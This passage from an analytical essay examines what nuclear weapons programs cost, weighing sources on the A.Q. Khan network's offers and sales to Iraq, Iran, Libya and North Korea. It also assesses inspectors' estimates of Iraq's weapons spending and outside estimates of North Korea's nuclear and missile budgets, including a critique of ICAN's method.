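The $300 million that the sellers said Pakistan had spent looks too low. It is close to what Khan claimed for his own laboratory, so it probably leaves out everyone else who worked on the bomb. Sethi cites Western intelligence estimates from 1984–85 that put the laboratory's spending at $550 to $700 million, compared with an official budget of $18 million. Those estimates come from a book by two journalists and are hard to believe for a single year, when they would have equaled about 2 percent of Pakistan's national output. But even if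 they cover several years, they would mean that the sellers understated Pakistan's spending by about half. That would also make the $150 million quoted to Iraq doubtful, since the sellers presented it as half of what Pakistan had paid.

The Iraqis were suspicious of the offer. In a note among the memos in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group* (1990), Jafar Dhia Jafar, the head of the nuclear weapons program, wrote that his staff used to ignore such proposals because hostile parties used them as traps. He still thought the matter should go to the minister and agreed that the Iraqis could ask the intermediary for a sample. A letter of 15 October requested one. Albright and Hinderstein (2004) report in *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* that former leaders of the program told inspectors no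 sample ever came. The Gulf War began three months after the offer.

Writers disagree about how close Iraq came to buying. Gulf News' *Saddam was close to buying nuclear package*, a press account based on David Albright's book about the network, says Saddam Hussein weighed the purchase. Ritter calls this untrue and says Jafar ignored the offer. *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010), from Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, says the program took the offer seriously. The memos show that Jafar did not ignore the offer, but the correspondence contains no reply from the minister and nothing from Saddam.

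It is also uncertain whether Khan approved the terms. The man who delivered the page said he worked for a company owned by Khan's brother, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB*. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer, and an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigation in the 1990s was inconclusive. The denial is harder to believe because the network later sold Libya weapon designs. The offer was probably genuine, but it was an opening price, and no bargaining or delivery followed.

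### Iran's small payments

Iran first bought from the network in 1987. Sethi cites secondhand IAEA estimates that even the smallest order would have earned Khan's laboratory more than $2 million. The laboratory was selling an older type of enrichment machine that Pakistan was replacing, and it had a warehouse full of spares. The price was therefore closer to that of surplus stock than to the cost of new equipment.

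The $3 million in the table comes from a businessman who worked as Khan's aide. He told the Malaysian police that Iran paid about that much in cash for used equipment in 1994 or 1995, and that the cash went to an apartment Khan used. He was describing his own part in a crime, so he had reason to shift attention to Khan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) confirms deliveries between 1994 and 1996, which supports his date but not his sum.

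The agency also concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods that Iran received in those years. Libya had made a deal with the network a few years earlier and was unhappy with what it got. If Libya had already paid for these goods, the network sold them twice.

The goods were poor quality, and in 1996 the network compensated Iran with drawings of a newer machine. Iran did not start work on that machine until 2002. Its officials told the IAEA this was because it lacked the technical ability. Iran had assigned only three researchers to the original project before 1993, and it could not make reliable machines until the end of the decade. By November 2007, twenty years after the first purchase, Iran was enriching uranium in a large plant, though more slowly than the plant's design allowed.

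The $3 million can only have been a small part of what that plant cost. For comparison, the civil nuclear power contracts that Iran left unfulfilled after the 1979 revolution were worth about $10 billion. The $3 million was not the cost of a bomb either. Iran says its enrichment work is also for civil purposes, and in 2007 the IAEA could not yet judge the original purpose of parts of the program.

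The claim about a warhead is much weaker. According to Iranian dissidents, whom Sethi cites through the same two journalists, General Beg traveled to Tehran around 1991 and offered a complete warhead or its blueprints for hundreds of millions of dollars. The dissidents stood to gain from alarming accounts of the Iranian government. Their figure is also at least forty times what the sellers had asked Iraq to pay for a design the year before. It is more plausible as the price of a finished weapon, but no document supports it.

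### North Korea's exchange

North Korea apparently exchanged ballistic missiles for Pakistani enrichment technology, under an agreement that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes. Reported prices for the missiles range from under $50 million to $200 million. The technology was worth that much to the two governments if it covered the whole price, but less if Pakistan also paid some cash, as it may have. Barter also makes the sale hard to find in either country's accounts.

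### Libya's $100 million

In March 2004, American officials told reporters that Libya had paid the network about $100 million (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004) gives the figure as "at least $100 million", apparently from the same briefing, so the two reports count as one source.

Later writers used the $100 million figure for other things. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* gives it as the value of an order that Libya placed in 1997. The Washington Times (2007) says that Khan himself "made $100 million", which is very unlikely if Libya paid about that much in total, because the network had to pay manufacturers and middlemen. The same article puts one engineer's contract for the Libyan project at 27 million euros, roughly a quarter to a third of the $100 million. A Malaysian factory received an order for the project worth about 13 million ringgit,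 or $3.4 million. The factory had about 30 permanent staff, and its managers thought the work was for the oil and gas industry.

Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments to the network. The agency compared Libya's account of its last and largest order with payment and shipping records and found them consistent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Two members of the network also pleaded guilty in a South African court in 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistani Government Seeks to Investigate A.Q. Khan's Activities* (2010) says the case file includes an affidavit by Khan's aide, the same man who described Iran's cash payment. This evidence leaves little doubt that Libya bought on a large scale, but the $100 million figure still rests on the American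 estimate.

That estimate may be too low. The American officials gave it before Libya admitted to a deal with Khan between 1989 and 1991, so they may not have counted what Libya paid for that deal, a sum that is still unknown. Libya at first told inspectors that its dealings with Khan began in 1995. According to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya admitted to earlier contacts only after members of the network contradicted its account.

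The $100 million also excludes what Libya bought elsewhere. Libya acquired a research reactor from the Soviet Union under a 1977 agreement and bought a uranium-processing plant in 1986. It also paid for its own staff and buildings for thirty years. Libya had no bomb, yet its payment to the network alone was about two-fifths of South Africa's declared cost for six bombs, at the 1993 exchange rate.

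### Why Libya had no working program

Libya had produced no enriched uranium when it gave up its weapons effort in December 2003. One explanation is that it ran out of time. American officials said one more large shipment would have given Libya everything it needed to start building bombs soon. Authorities in Italy seized part of a consignment in October 2003, and Western intelligence had already penetrated the network. The CIA paid a family of Swiss engineers in the network $10 million over four years for information that helped end Libya's program, according to a New York Times report summarized by Dawn. That was about a tenth of what Libya had spent with the network.

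The seizure explains why some equipment never arrived, but the IAEA's findings suggest that Libya would have struggled anyway. In 1984, when Khan first offered his technology, a senior Libyan official judged that it required more resources and technical skill than the country had. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working enrichment machine. Khan's equipment began to arrive in 1997, and Libya took until October 2000 to test one machine successfully. By April 2002 it had begun to assemble several small groups of machines but had finished none. It then moved them for security reasons, so secrecy also delayed the work.

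Libya had even less capacity to build the bomb itself. The network delivered weapon design documents in late 2001 or early 2002, but Libya said it never worked on them. The IAEA found no sign of such work and concluded that Libya could not design or make the parts of a weapon. This is evidence against the American claim that Libya was one shipment away from building bombs.

The shortage of trained people seems to have mattered most. The network did offer training, and according to the Malaysian police, a middleman twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians abroad to learn to operate a machine tool. That is a small group to run a new industry, compared with the hundreds of students Pakistan had sent abroad. Sethi says that Libya could not use what it had imported and that inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original packing.

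Organizational changes are a weaker explanation for the last phase. The government bodies in charge of Libya's program changed several times between 1986 and 2003, which must have made it harder to keep experienced staff and finish projects. But one person ran the program from 1995, when Libya went back to Khan, and progress was still slow. The changes may do more to explain the earlier failures. Libya acquired a design for a uranium plant in 1982 but never built it, partly assembled the plant it bought in 1986 but never ran it, and dropped a plutonium extraction project at the end of the 1980s after it had reached a detailed design. None of these projects depended on Khan, and all had stalled long before the seizure in 2003.

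Iran seems to have paid the network far less than Libya and ended up with a working plant. It made many of the parts in its own workshops, most of which belonged to military industries, and brought in a university when the work ran into difficulty. Libya tried to buy nearly everything from the network, including a workshop for making parts. The two payments are a poor measure of what each country spent, because Iran spent more at home than on the network and Libya's deal ended early. Iran also took about a decade after its first purchase to get working machines.

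## Inspectors' findings on Iraq's spending before 1991

In October 1990, when A.Q. Khan's sellers offered Iraq a nuclear bomb for about $150 million, Iraq had probably already spent several billion dollars trying to make its own. Few people outside Iraq knew how large that effort was until after Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991. The cease-fire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors get rid of them. The inspectors could then visit the factories, question the staff and read the files of programs that Iraq had meant to keep secret.

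The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear program, and a new UN body, UNSCOM, inspected the others. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, later compiled a long history of Iraq's weapons programs but left out the nuclear one because it was the atomic agency's responsibility (UNMOVIC 2006). Partly for this reason, no single set of accounts covers all of Iraq's programs. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country again and reported in 2004.

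### From buildings to money

Iraq's first declaration, on 19 April 1991, denied that it had any prohibited nuclear material, according to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, a Washington research group. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq declared only part of its chemical and missile programs and tried to hide its nuclear and biological programs entirely. In July 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered his officials to destroy many undeclared weapons in secret. They kept no proper record of what they destroyed, which made counting much harder for the inspectors.

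In August 1995 Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government, afraid of what he would reveal, handed over about half a million pages of documents that had been hidden on a farm. These included the offer from Khan's sellers. That year Iraq also acknowledged that its biological program had been offensive (UNSCOM 1995).

To estimate what a program had cost, inspectors first had to establish what Iraq had bought for it. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* describes how they copied brand names and serial numbers from machines, read the labels on crates, and then asked the manufacturers and their governments for details of the sales. Sellers usually had a copy of the contract, even if Iraq had burned its own. Codes on bank accounts and letters of credit identified the Iraqi organization that had paid. In one case, original packaging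 led inspectors to a supplier whose sales records helped force Iraq's admission about biological weapons.

Inspectors worked out the size of the chemical weapons staff in a similar way. Iraq named about 200 people, and inspectors found another 1,400 names in documents, including the telephone directory of the main chemical site and the records of Ba'ath party meetings. UNMOVIC's *Interlinks between Iraq's Weapons Programmes* estimates the staff at 1,500 to 2,000, so Iraq had named about a tenth of them.

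The method is better for counting machines than for adding up payments. Salaries and local building work left no foreign contracts, so the figures for these come mostly from Iraq's own declarations. UNSCOM reported that Iraqis had burned financial records at a state bank just before an inspection in 1991. Gaps in the serial numbers of a ledger of foreign purchases that Iraq handed over in 2002 showed that 139 entries were missing for three of the years it covered. Eight years after the war, UNSCOM (1999) was still waiting for several foreign governments to supply information about Iraqi purchases.

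Internal documents can also overstate a program's progress. Imad Khadduri, a scientist in the nuclear program, copied the secret files of its head, Jafar Dhia Jafar, to an optical disc in 1991. The Washington Times (2003) reports that he found "blatant exaggeration" in a 1990 progress report to Saddam. Iraqi officials had known about this problem since at least January 1979, when the government dissolved its first institute for chemical and biological weapons research and imprisoned some of the staff for overstating their achievements.

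### The nuclear figure

The Middle East Policy Council's article says early estimates put the value of the nuclear program at about $5 billion and later ones doubled this. The higher figure also appeared early. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* gives a range of $5 to $10 billion, citing testimony that Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador to the UN, gave to Congress on 18 July 1991. That was less than two weeks after Iraq first admitted to a secret enrichment program, and before inspectors had seen most of the documents.

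The range became widely known through *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, a 1992 article in *Physics Today*. It values the equipment and personnel that Iraq deployed between 1981 and 1991 at "on the order of" $5 to $10 billion, and estimates the workforce at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. David Kay, who co-wrote it, had led the first nuclear inspections and given the same staff figures to a Senate committee in October 1991. Pickering's testimony, Kay's testimony and the article all came from officials who were sharing information, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

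NTI says Iraq spent $5 to $10 billion exploring ways to enrich uranium, while the *Physics Today* article gives the same range for the whole program, including weapon design. The article is the better guide because Kay had seen the sites, but if NTI is right, the full program cost more.

The figure is also a valuation of plant and staff rather than a total of what Iraq paid. As with the American estimate for China, Western prices would overstate the cost of local labor. They would understate the cost of foreign equipment bought through middlemen, since longer chains of buyers raised the price, according to UNMOVIC. A valuation could also miss work that left little behind. For example, Iraq spent about five years on one enrichment method, in three large buildings, and gave it up in 1987.

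### How many people

NTI, citing an August 1991 document from CIA files, estimates that Iraq's atomic energy commission and secret weapons organization together had about 7,000 staff at their height. UNMOVIC reports that the Iraq Survey Group counted "several thousand". Both figures are far below Kay's total of 27,000.

The simplest explanation is that the 7,000 people worked for the two organizations that ran the program, and the 20,000 worked in the construction crews and state factories that served it. NTI counts ten major nuclear sites and more than twenty factories that made equipment and materials. Some of those factories also had other customers, so an estimator has to decide how many of their workers to count.

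In that case the 7,000 cannot all have been scientists, because any organization of that size also employs technicians, guards and clerks. In UNMOVIC's breakdown of the chemical program, about 60 people had doctorates and some 200 were engineers, together 13 to 17 percent of the staff. The same share of 7,000 would be roughly 900 to 1,200. A nuclear program needs more scientists than a chemical one, so the true number was probably higher, but 7,000 scientists would have been remarkable for a country of 18 million people.

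Dividing the money by the staff gives a rough check on both. The Manhattan Project cost about $170,000, in 1996 dollars, for each person it employed at its peak. Iraq's $5 to $10 billion is $185,000 to $370,000 per person for a staff of 27,000, which is plausible for a program that lasted ten years, compared with the Manhattan Project's four. For a staff of 7,000, it is $700,000 to $1.4 million per person. The money figure therefore makes sense only if it includes the factories and building sites, so quoting $10 billion for a program of 7,000 people combines a broad count of the money with a narrow count of the staff.

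### What Iraqi officials said

Jafar estimated that Israel's 1981 air strike on the Osirak reactor, which Iraq had bought openly from France, cost Iraq almost $1 billion. He said the strike prompted the secret enrichment program. The $5 to $10 billion figure covers spending after the strike, so a total for all Iraq's nuclear work since the mid-1970s would have to include the reactor as well.

Khadduri's complaint is about exaggerated progress, not spending, but it still matters to the valuation because an estimator who believed the progress reports would overestimate how much work was finished. It does not apply to the buildings and machines that inspectors saw for themselves.

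The Iraq Survey Group's report helps explain why good accounts of the spending may never have existed. From 1988 Husayn Kamil controlled the ministry of industry, the atomic energy commission and the secret nuclear organization. His marriage to Saddam's daughter let him act outside the law and with very little financial oversight, and his successor told the investigators that nobody could control him.

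The report also estimates that Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, cost $150 billion. The nuclear program cost the equivalent of 3 to 7 percent of that, which is more than the Manhattan Project's share of American spending in World War II.

A total closer to $5 billion than $10 billion is easier to defend, because the staff counts from NTI and the Iraq Survey Group are lower than Kay's and Iraqi labor was cheap. But the free use of state factories suggests a higher total, and nobody has published a breakdown that would settle the question. Even $5 billion is about a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost.

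The claim that Saudi Arabia gave Iraq up to $5 billion in return for nuclear technology is much weaker. It comes from Mohammed al-Khilewi, the Saudi diplomat who also said that his country had paid for Pakistan's bomb. The Moscow Times' *Saudis Funded Saddam* repeats it from a British newspaper. Iraq certainly borrowed heavily from its Gulf neighbors for the war with Iran, and al-Khilewi may have been describing some of that money.

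### Chemical and biological spending

Iraq's biological weapons program was its smallest, but it has the best yearly spending figures. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* reproduces the spending that Iraq declared for 1985 to 1990, which totaled about $76 million. Iraq declared $1.5 million for 1985 to 1987 combined, $63 million for 1988, $8.5 million for 1989 and $3.2 million for 1990. Construction of the main plant accounted for $60 million of the total, and equipment and materials for only $4 million.

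Most of the total depends on one exchange rate. UNMOVIC converted Iraqi dinars at $3 each, close to the official rate, and called the result a very rough approximation. By the late 1980s, dinars sold for far less on the unofficial market. Nearly all the spending except equipment was in dinars, so at $1 to the dinar the six-year total would fall to about $28 million.

The declared total also leaves a lot out:

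- The bombs and missile warheads came from other state factories and do not appear in the table.
- The program took over several civilian plants and paid nothing for them.
- Other ministries lent staff and services without charge.
- Much of the production equipment came from Iraqi plants that had bought it earlier for legitimate work.

No one audited the figures. Requests for money went straight to Husayn Kamil, who approved funding from the general budget of a larger research center. UNMOVIC concluded that the program probably cost "many tens of millions of dollars", and that even twice the declared sum would be small compared with spending on the chemical and missile programs.

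UNMOVIC says only that the chemical program cost at least several hundred million dollars. It also gives a rough division of spending across the programs it investigated, with 54 percent going to chemical weapons, 40 percent to missiles and 6 percent to biological weapons. If the biological share is the declared $76 million, the chemical program cost about $690 million and the missiles about $510 million. These sums fit UNMOVIC's description, but any error in the biological figure carries over to them. The division covers buildings, production equipment and running costs, but not the price of the Soviet-made missiles that Iraq modified.

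The chemical program had about 1,000 people at its main site between 1987 and 1989, and about 80 percent of its staff with doctorates had trained at foreign universities. The biological program had about 100 people, of whom perhaps 25 were essential.

| Program | Active years | Estimated spending | Staff | Basis of the spending figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1981–91 | $5–10 billion | 7,000 in the main organizations, 27,000 with supporting workers | Early valuation of plant and staff |
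| Chemical | 1978–91 | Several hundred million dollars, perhaps $690 million | 1,500–2,000 | UNMOVIC's rough division of spending |
| Biological | 1985–91 | $76 million declared, more in reality | About 100 | Iraq's declaration, unaudited |

On these figures, the nuclear program cost about 7 to 15 times as much as the chemical program, which cost about nine times as much as the biological one. The gap between the chemical and biological programs is probably exaggerated, because the biological program got so much without paying for it. It also started late and could use what others had built. The chemical weapons site housed the first biological team and paid for some of its research in 1985 and 1986, and the biological bombs came from factories that already made casings for chemical weapons.

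The number of active years also depends on whether early research is counted. Iraq began chemical research in 1971 and did some biological research between 1974 and 1978. UNMOVIC found that at least five of the early biological researchers contributed to the later program, although Iraq denied any connection. No published figure includes the cost of this early work.

### Oil money and state companies as cover

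Iraq paid for its weapons programs with oil money, and a sharp rise in prices in 1979 brought a windfall of foreign currency the next year. Because the state owned the oil, foreign companies saw the government as a reliable customer with very good credit. UNMOVIC counted over 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks in deals for the chemical, biological and missile programs. Iraq was also building refineries, dams and fertilizer plants, so it could order large amounts of industrial equipment without attracting much attention.

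The war soon used up the windfall and put Iraq deep in debt. Oil exports earned it about $10 billion a year for much of the 1980s, and the nuclear program's average of $500 million to $1 billion a year would have taken 5 to 10 percent of that. The program kept growing anyway, which suggests that Saddam gave it high priority.

Before 1984 Iraq had little need to disguise its purchases. There were no international controls on most of what it wanted, and its weapons organizations often bought directly from foreign firms. After UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, some governments began to require export licenses, and Iraq then relied more on civilian bodies to place its orders.

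Some of these were real organizations with other work. The state body for oil refineries bought hundreds of pieces of equipment for the chemical program. A trade ministry unit that imported scientific instruments became, in the words of an official order of January 1986, "the civilian cover" for the research center that ran the biological program. The unit stayed in the ministry, but its staff belonged to the research center. The health and agriculture ministries also placed orders.

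Other covers were just names. The main chemical weapons complex was officially a pesticide company, according to *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*, an annex to the Iraq Survey Group's report. The secret nuclear organization was called Petrochemical Complex 3. A 1992 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Iraq's shop-till-you-drop nuclear program*, also lists car manufacturing and dairy production among the projects that hid nuclear purchases.

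This kind of cover distorts cost estimates. The spending appears in the accounts of the oil, trade and health ministries, which were also buying for real refineries and hospitals, so an investigator who counted all their imports would greatly overestimate what the weapons programs cost. Iraq also paid intermediaries to disguise its purchases. It bought more than it needed of some items in case its suppliers cut it off, so it spent part of the money on stocks it never used.

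### What Iraq had by January 1991

The chemical program produced results first, going from an idea in 1978 to production in 1981. Iraq used chemical weapons heavily in the war with Iran, and according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the war convinced Saddam that they had been necessary to stop Iranian mass infantry attacks. The biological program had filled some bombs and missile warheads by the time of the Gulf War, but the group judged that these were not the most effective way to deliver the agents inside them.

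When the bombing began in January 1991, Iraq had no nuclear weapon and had not made enough fissile material for one. It had one industrial enrichment plant starting up and much of the equipment for another kind, and construction of the buildings where it meant to make bombs was well advanced. The inspectors thought that with the first plant, Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The bomb design was unfinished, and the atomic agency's inspectors thought the Iraqi scientists were only beginning to understand some of its hardest problems.

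After invading Kuwait, Iraq also tried to build a single bomb more quickly by using fuel it had bought for its research reactors, which international inspectors were monitoring. American intelligence estimated at the time that this would take six months to a year and that the bomb would be too big for a missile. The war stopped the work. A bomb made this way would have looked cheap because Iraq had paid for the fuel years earlier for a civil program.

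If Iraq had continued with its main plan and spent at its average rate for another 18 to 30 months, enough material for one bomb would have cost roughly $6 to $12 billion. The low end is more than three times the highest reasonable estimate for Pakistan's first weapon.

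## Outside estimates of North Korea's nuclear and missile spending

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. Unlike Iraq, it has never had to open its factories to inspectors after losing a war. The government announces what share of its budget goes to defense but publishes no accounts for its weapons. International inspectors have had no access since 2009, and no defector who handled the program's money has given a public account of it. Every cost figure therefore comes from outsiders, mostly in South Korea, where officials have tended to publish them alongside the amount of corn the money could have bought.

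### Totals from Seoul

In January 2016 The Japan Times reported a South Korean government analysis that put the North's total nuclear spending at $1.1 billion to $3.2 billion. The same month the news agency UPI, citing officials in Seoul, gave $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion for nuclear weapons and another $1.7 billion for missiles. Adding the missiles to the higher nuclear figure gives $3.2 billion, so the top of the first range probably includes both programs.

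The nuclear part of the estimate dates from around North Korea's third nuclear test, in February 2013. In *How Much Did North Korea Spend on Missiles Despite Economic Failure?*, Yang breaks it down into $600 to $700 million for building nuclear facilities, $200 to $400 million for uranium enrichment, $160 to $230 million for making and testing weapons, and $100 to $200 million for basic research on nuclear fusion.

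In 2022, the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a state-run research institute in Seoul, estimated that North Korea had spent up to $1.6 billion on nuclear weapons since the 1970s, according to *North Korea spends billions on developing nukes as people starve*, a report in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen. The sums for facilities and enrichment are the same as in the older estimate. The top of the range was only $100 million higher, although three more tests had taken place by then.

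KIDA's total also conflicts with its own estimate that a nuclear test costs $110 to $160 million. Six tests at that price would cost $660 to $960 million, but KIDA's total includes only $300 to $500 million for the tests and everything else besides the facilities and the enrichment plant. If the price per test is right, the program cost about $1.5 to $2.1 billion. However, that price may include work that KIDA counted elsewhere, such as making the device.

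The older breakdown allows a rough estimate of what the first weapon cost. The 2006 device used plutonium, so the enrichment and fusion research can be left out. Facilities and weapon work total $760 to $930 million, but that includes two later tests and a power reactor begun around 2010, so the first weapon cost less. A cost somewhat below $900 million would fall within the range of $500 million to $1.8 billion for Pakistan. Neither breakdown has a line for the enrichment technology that North Korea got from A.Q. Khan's network in exchange for missiles.

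*3,000 experts run NK nuclear program* (Lee, 2012) quotes an anonymous nuclear expert who said North Korea must have spent at least $6.58 billion, about four times KIDA's later figure, and employed some 3,000 specialists. The number of specialists has some support from a defense source, who told the same newspaper that Kim Kye-gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, had also mentioned 3,000 engineers when he asked South Korea to pay compensation for laying them off. Kim had an obvious reason to name a high number, however. Nobody has corroborated the $6.58 billion.

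| Estimate | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean government, reported 2016 | $1.1–3.2 billion | Whole program, to about 2013 | Nuclear weapons, probably with missiles at the high end |
| KIDA, 2022 | $1.1–1.6 billion | Since the 1970s | Nuclear weapons, including six tests |
| Anonymous expert, 2012 | At least $6.58 billion | Whole program, to 2012 | Unclear |
| ICAN, first estimate | $620 million | 2019 alone | Nuclear weapons and their missiles |
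| ICAN, newest estimate | $656 million | 2025 alone | Nuclear weapons and their missiles |

KIDA's total for half a century is about two and a half times ICAN's estimate for a single year. ICAN includes missiles and the cost of running an arsenal, which explains part of the gap, but the two estimates also use almost entirely different methods.

### How ICAN reaches $656 million

ICAN's figure for North Korea is a share estimate based on national income. ICAN calculated the 2025 figure in four steps:

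1. South Korea's central bank put North Korea's national income in 2024 at 44.4 trillion South Korean won.
2. ICAN takes 35 percent of that as military spending, which is 15.5 trillion won. (The report misprints this as 1.55 trillion, but the next step uses the correct sum.)
3. It takes 6 percent of military spending as nuclear, which is 932 billion won.
4. At about 1,420 won to the dollar, 932 billion won is $656 million.

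Both percentages are old. The 35 percent comes from dividing KIDA's estimate of North Korea's 2009 military spending, $8.77 billion, by that year's national income. North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK military spending estimated at US$8.7b, but rumors of problems grow* (2011) gives that income as $25 billion. KIDA calculated its figure at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The $25 billion appears to have been converted at ordinary exchange rates, so the two figures may not be comparable.

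The 6 percent comes from Blair and Brown (2011), *World Spending on Nuclear Weapons Surpasses $1 Trillion per Decade*, a study for the disarmament group Global Zero. Blair and Brown estimated the program at $500 million a year, without explaining how, and then noted that this was about 6 percent of North Korea's $8.8 billion military budget. They warned that any estimate for North Korea has a wide margin of error, and argued that the error hardly matters to a world total of about $100 billion a year. That is a fair defense of their total, but it does not make the North Korean figure more reliable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, said that working out the nuclear spending of such secretive countries is nearly impossible.

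Multiplying the two percentages cancels out the military budget, because the first is $8.77 billion divided by national income and the second is $500 million divided by almost the same amount, $8.8 billion. The result is $500 million divided by $25 billion, or 2 percent of national income. ICAN's method therefore raises Blair and Brown's $500 million in line with North Korea's income. That alone gives about $625 million for 2025, and rounding 5.7 percent up to 6 accounts for the rest of ICAN's estimate.

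The table shows how much changing one assumption at a time affects the result. One alternative uses the much smaller military budget of about $1.47 billion that the defense publisher Janes (2024) gave for 2023.

| Change to ICAN's calculation | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | $656 million |
| Exchange rate of 1,215 won to the dollar, which ICAN used in 2020 | $767 million |
| Military share of 25 percent of income instead of 35 | $469 million |
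| Nuclear share of 4 percent, which ICAN uses for China | $437 million |
| Nuclear share of 10 percent, which ICAN uses for Pakistan | $1.09 billion |
| Military budget of $1.47 billion from Janes | $88 million |

Each percentage point added to the nuclear share raises the estimate by $109 million, and each point added to the military share raises it by about $19 million. The last result is too low to take seriously, because it applies the 6 percent to a budget that the percentage was not meant for. If the military budget was as small as Janes says, Blair and Brown's $500 million would be about a third of it. The same objection applies to changing the military share alone. The main uncertainty is in the $500 million, and no better figure for 2011 is available to check it against.

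The method also can't detect a change in the weapons program. ICAN's *Enough is Enough* (2020) used the same percentages to estimate $620 million for 2019 and credited North Korea with 35 weapons. ICAN's newest report credits the country with 60. Between the two reports, the estimate rose by 24 percent in South Korean won, exactly as much as national income, but by only 6 percent in dollars because the won had lost value.

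Alicia Sanders-Zakre, who designed ICAN's method, calls its findings "a best estimate" in Ploughshares' *Why What We Don't Know About Nuclear Weapons Spending Is a Problem*. For North Korea, the method can't support an estimate more precise than several hundred million dollars a year.

### Missiles

Observers abroad can at least count missile launches, so the uncertainty is mainly in the price of each. Bruce Bennett of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated in 2022 that an intercontinental missile launch cost North Korea $20 to $30 million, a medium-range one $10 to $15 million and a short-range one $3 to $5 million, as Yang reports.

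ICAN cites a South Korean newspaper's figures of 6.8 billion North Korean won ($5 million) for a short-range launch and 41 billion ($45 million) for an intercontinental one. The two conversions imply different exchange rates. The sums were probably in South Korean won, which would make the second about $30 million and put both at the top of Bennett's ranges.

KIDA's estimates for 2022 imply different costs per missile. In June it put the cost of developing and testing that year's first 33 missiles at $400 to $650 million, according to Defense Mirror's *North Korea Spends $650M on Missile Tests in 2022* (2022). Later in the year it put the cost of launching 63 ballistic missiles at more than $560 million, according to Daum's *North Korea spends money it needs for food on missiles*. That works out to $12 to $20 million per missile in the first estimate and about $9 million in the second, possibly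 because the first includes development costs.

KIDA's second figure puts the cost of launches alone at $560 million in 2022. That would have used up most of the $600 to $700 million that ICAN estimates for the whole nuclear and missile budget, leaving very little for warheads, fissile material and new missiles. Some of the missiles were not meant for nuclear warheads, and 2022 was an unusually busy year, but ICAN's figure still looks low if KIDA's prices are right.

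Estimates differ most for the large rockets that North Korea launched in 2012, officially to put satellites into orbit. An official at South Korea's Unification Ministry said the year's rocket program had cost about $1.3 billion, made up of $600 million for two rockets, $400 million for the launch site and $300 million for related facilities, according to Zee News (2012). South Korea's intelligence service later gave a total of about 1.03 trillion won, or roughly $850 million, for missile development, the same launch site and satellites. Yuri Karash, a Russian space expert who observed one of the launches, thought the rocket and satellite had cost $50 to $60 million. A Japanese newspaper reported that North Korea's ruling party had told members in a lecture that a launch took $30 million. Estimates for what seems to be the same kind of rocket run from $30 million to $300 million per rocket.

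### Pyongyang's objection

In November 2022 a North Korean propaganda outlet, Ryugyong, attacked South Korean reports that recent launches had cost $300 million. According to Jang's *North Korea*, a South Korean press article, Ryugyong argued that labor, land and raw materials have entirely different prices in a socialist country, and that the real cost was less than a tenth of the estimate.

North Korea had reason to play down the cost, since the reports accused it of spending money on missiles that it should have spent on food. But the point about prices is sound. Kim Min-gyu, a former North Korean diplomat in Moscow who defected in 2009, told Reuters that the program did not cost much because "their workforce works for free" and it imported only a few key parts, NDTV reported. Kim had no reason to defend the government, but as a diplomat he may not have known the program's costs.

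The wages an estimate assumes can greatly change its total. ICAN cites an average salary for a state worker of 1.08 million North Korean won a year, which it converts to $1,393. At that rate, 3,000 specialists would cost $4.2 million a year, or $42 million over ten years. At $50,000 each, a modest salary for an engineer in a rich country, they would cost $1.5 billion over the same period, almost KIDA's total for the whole program. Even $1,393 is probably too high, because ICAN's conversion uses a rate close to the official one. For much of the 2010s a dollar bought about 8,000 won on the street, which would make the salary worth about $135.

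Outside estimates for the program as a whole are still unlikely to be ten times too high. North Korea pays at least as much as other buyers for imported parts, and usually more, because sanctions force it to buy through middlemen. If imports make up a fifth of an outside estimate, the real cost can't be less than a fifth of that estimate, even if everything produced at home is free. For the real cost to be less than a tenth of the estimate, imports would have to make up less than 10 percent of it. That could be true of a short-range missile North Korea has built for decades, but it is less plausible for a new enrichment plant.

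The same problem affects estimates of the military budget. North Korea said it spent $570 million on its military in 2009, while KIDA estimated 15 times as much. For 2014, the announced share of the budget implied $1.15 billion and KIDA estimated $10.2 billion, according to North Korean Economy Watch. A South Korean defense official said the declared sum covered only maintenance and left out new weapons. The gap therefore includes both hidden spending and the difference between North Korean prices and the ones KIDA used, but no one outside the country can separate the two.

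South Korean prices give some idea of what a similar program would cost a country that has to pay its engineers. They are a poor guide to how much food North Korea gave up, because it couldn't have bought foreign corn with its builders' unpaid labor. The official who priced the 2012 rockets said the money would have bought 4.6 million tons of corn, which is true only if North Korea spent all of it in foreign currency.

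### Fifty warheads or a hundred and fifty

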